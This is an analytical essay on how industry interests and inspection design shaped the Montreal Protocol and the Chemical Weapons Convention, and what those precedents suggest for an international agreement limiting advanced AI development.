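Producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans because European governments rejected the American approach. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that American makers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban.

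In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs altogether. DuPont and other companies formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist. New regulation soon became unlikely, because the Reagan administration disliked it and new scientific reports predicted much less damage to the ozone layer. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

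Regulation remained a threat because of a lawsuit. The EPA had formally found that CFCs were dangerous, and the Clean Air Act required it to act on that finding. When it didn't, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the administration knew that without a treaty American companies would be the only ones facing a ban. NRDC has reason to play up its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe the same fear inside the industry. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By 1986 a DuPont manager and the Alliance's director both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

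### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support international limits, and DuPont then did the same. In its statement, DuPont argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and asked that any further American rules be consistent with international agreements.

The threat of domestic regulation can make a company want a treaty. Suppose DuPont loses nothing if there are no limits and 10 under a treaty, but loses 20 under an American rule alone because foreign rivals take its customers. If it fights all limits and the chance of an American rule is *p*, it loses 20*p* on average. It should therefore support the treaty if *p* is above one half.

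DuPont also stood to profit from CFC substitutes. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few rivals could make them, and refrigerator buyers would barely notice the increase because the gas was a small part of the price. But customers would not pay more while cheap CFCs were legal, so only governments could create the market. If the profit on substitutes offset 6 of the 10 units that the treaty cost, a 20 percent chance of an American rule would be enough to win DuPont over.

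DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science, and their own scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer. Yet the company wanted a slower transition than the EPA did. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve CFCs by the end of the century, and DuPont preferred this to a faster phase-out under American law. Even when governments agreed on the treaty, a DuPont spokeswoman saw "no imminent hazard" that required cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

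Six months later a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Congress was then considering bills that went further than the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted. Smith (1998) writes that members of the Alliance felt betrayed when DuPont abandoned their shared position. The industry never had to reach full agreement, because it was enough that the largest producer expected to do well under a treaty and said so.

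The existing American ban on aerosols helped the negotiations less than the threat of a new American rule. In the early talks, the United States proposed that every country ban aerosols, as it had done. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which it had already adopted and which left its factories room to grow. Each proposal would have required nothing new of the side making it. The two sides were still deadlocked in 1985, when they signed a general convention in Vienna that set no limits. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by limiting each country's total production and consumption and letting the country choose which uses to cut.

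European producers still suspected that DuPont had changed its mind because it had secretly developed a substitute. DuPont would support the protocol only if American officials could assure it that the treaty gave the Europeans no advantage.

### Trade limits and payments

Countries that stayed out of the treaty could have attracted CFC factories and sold to everyone else. The protocol's trade rules, set out in *Article 4* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), were meant to prevent this. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They would later ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and consider a ban on goods made using CFCs. They also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members. A non-member could escape the import bans by proving that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

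China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used few CFCs, but by 1989 China had twelve factories making them and India had four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Even if they complied, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have raised world CFC production to twice its 1986 level. The Chinese and Indian governments argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to solve it.

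In June 1990 the members met in London, agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund would have up to $240 million over three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Of this, $40 million depended on China joining and another $40 million on India joining. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records Britain's offer of at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

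At the end of the meeting, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in June 1991, and Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, notes that the treaty's members then raised the fund to $200 million. India joined a year later.

China and India joined for somewhat different reasons. China wanted its exporters to keep their foreign markets, and its environment agency gained staff and influence by running the projects. India was more reluctant because two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that officials could hardly find, and because the government feared depending on foreign companies for the substitutes. Pfluger thinks that aid and the threat of trade sanctions outweighed these worries.

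The trade limits had been in the treaty since 1987 without bringing in either country, so the money seems to have been decisive. But money alone might not have been enough. Existing members accounted for more than 90 percent of production and consumption in 1990, so a country that stayed out would lose most of the world market. The fund also cost little for what it achieved. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that it had allocated $570 million by the late 1990s, with China the largest recipient. World production of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 71 percent in about ten years.

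### How industry helped design inspections

A ban on chemical weapons is hard to check because ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. The United States had about 20,000 chemical plants at the time.

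American companies once made chemical weapons, and some lobbied successfully against the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam made them wary of military work. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical capacity, began supporting talks on a worldwide ban. Its members no longer made the weapons, opposing a ban would have looked terrible, and the association wanted to help write the treaty rather than receive a finished text it disliked. In 1990 two American companies refused to sell the Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

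Chemical producers in different countries disagreed about inspections until a conference in Canberra in September 1989. There, the trade associations of the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia promised to work for a ban on chemical weapons. Australia's chief industry delegate told the Los Angeles Times (*Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*) that the world's chemical industry had never before "made a statement on anything". The industry's representatives then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

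In June 1991 the associations asked for more inspections than governments had planned. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that handled listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies proposed random visits to any plant capable of making weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden and make cheating harder. The American government liked the idea at first, but then worried about inspectors visiting its own secret military sites and helped narrow the proposal. The final treaty covered more plants than the earlier draft but fewer than the companies had suggested.

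Governments and companies also rehearsed the inspections. A United Nations record from 1991 lists joint practice inspections by Germany and Britain and a separate one by New Zealand. The American association tested the reporting forms and inspection procedures at its members' plants.

Trade secrets were the industry's main worry. The treaty protects them in several ways:

- Inspectors give notice and work within time limits. At a plant making widely used listed chemicals, they give 120 hours' notice and stay for up to 24 hours.
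- At the most sensitive plants, the government and the inspectorate agree in advance which areas and records inspectors may see.
- If one country accuses another of cheating, inspectors can go to undeclared sites, but the host can cover equipment and negotiate what they see.
- Governments can reject individual inspectors beforehand.

These limits are workable because inspectors only need to know whether a plant is making a banned chemical, and they can often find this out without learning how it makes its legal ones. An AI inspector could similarly check whether a training run stays below a computation limit without copying the code, but judging whether the resulting model is dangerous would require much more access. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to both code and data centres, which labs would find far harder to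 accept.

### The Senate vote and the late American law

The United States signed the convention in January 1993 but still needed the Senate's consent. Opponents focused on the treaty's effect on small companies. At an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the chairman, Jesse Helms, complained that the association represented only 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, who thought big companies' skill at handling regulation was a barrier to smaller competitors. Critics of Anthropic's proposals make much the same complaint.

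The complaint was weaker than it sounded, because more than 90 percent of the roughly 2,000 plants that would have to report could use a three-page form, and officials expected inspectors to visit about 40 plants a year. A second trade association, made up mostly of small businesses, also supported the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

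Rejecting the treaty would also have cost the industry sales. Members could not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and after three years the ban would extend to a second list of chemicals, which had some commercial uses. For the most widely used chemicals, buyers outside the treaty would have to certify a peaceful purpose. Washington had insisted on these penalties, which would have fallen on American companies. Supporters of the treaty put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year, or about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. That loss could explain some of the lobbying, but not why the association had supported a ban since 1978.

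The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The United States and China both formally joined the next day, four days before it took effect.

American companies still had no legal duty to report anything. The treaty gave each country 30 days to declare its relevant plants, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and the president took another eight months to divide the work among agencies. In *Still Rudderless*, Smithson called the United States a violator of the treaty and reported that China, France, Germany and Italy had threatened to stop inspections on their own soil until the United States submitted its declaration. The 1998 law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

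*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this law as a precedent for binding private companies. But the law passed late even with a supportive industry and a willing president, which is a bad sign for the draft agreement's 120-day deadline for registering chips.

| | Ozone | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Settled at home first | A ban on most aerosol uses | Industry's support for a treaty, and an end to American weapons production in 1990 |
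| Settled abroad | Cuts of half, then a full phase-out, with trade limits and a fund | A complete ban, with inspections and trade limits |
| Worked out in parallel | Plans for wider American rules and for a treaty | Trial inspections and the treaty's inspection rules |
| Settled at home later | A faster American phase-out, by the end of 1995, and a tax on CFCs | The law that made companies report and admit inspectors |

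### How AI differs

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies, and payments to those who would otherwise lose out. An AI lab that slows down can still sell its existing models or more specialised ones, but unlike DuPont, it has no more expensive substitute that customers must buy once the law bans the original. Chemical weapons were even easier for industry to give up, because companies no longer made them. The closest AI equivalent to DuPont may be a lab that expects to meet safety rules at lower cost than its rivals. Such a lab could support regulation for the same reasons DuPont did, and its rivals would be as suspicious as DuPont's were.

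AI companies also face a weaker threat of domestic regulation. DuPont expected American rules if it did nothing, whereas in September 2026 the president told AI companies to police themselves. The less an AI company fears a costly American law, the less it needs a treaty to protect it from foreign competitors. If AI companies did want a treaty, they could lobby for it together with little antitrust risk, as the chemical makers did.

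Production is a better point of comparison, because a handful of companies made most CFCs and a handful make most advanced AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models the monitoring of computing power on chemical weapons inspections, with reports from chips, records from cloud companies, audits of data centres and surprise inspections. But a limit on computation weakens as methods improve, unlike a limit on CFCs, since a ton of a given CFC does the same damage every year. Chemical weapons inspections don't guarantee compliance either. No member had used its right to demand a surprise inspection by mid-1999, and Syria secretly kept some of its chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

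China's position has also changed. In 1990 it was a latecomer, and other countries could offer it market access and better technology. In AI it is the main rival, more like the European producers of 1987. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to start withholding them, though it could still offer to relax the restrictions.

The largest difference between CFCs and AI is how much a cheater could gain. No company or country expected to gain decisive power over its rivals by making more CFCs, even in secret. Around 2013, factories in eastern China began illegally using CFC-11, an old ingredient of plastic foam. Scientists reported the rise in emissions in 2018, China cracked down, and the emissions fell. The ozone layer could survive five years of cheating, but discovering a secret AI project with a five-year head start might come too late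 to matter.
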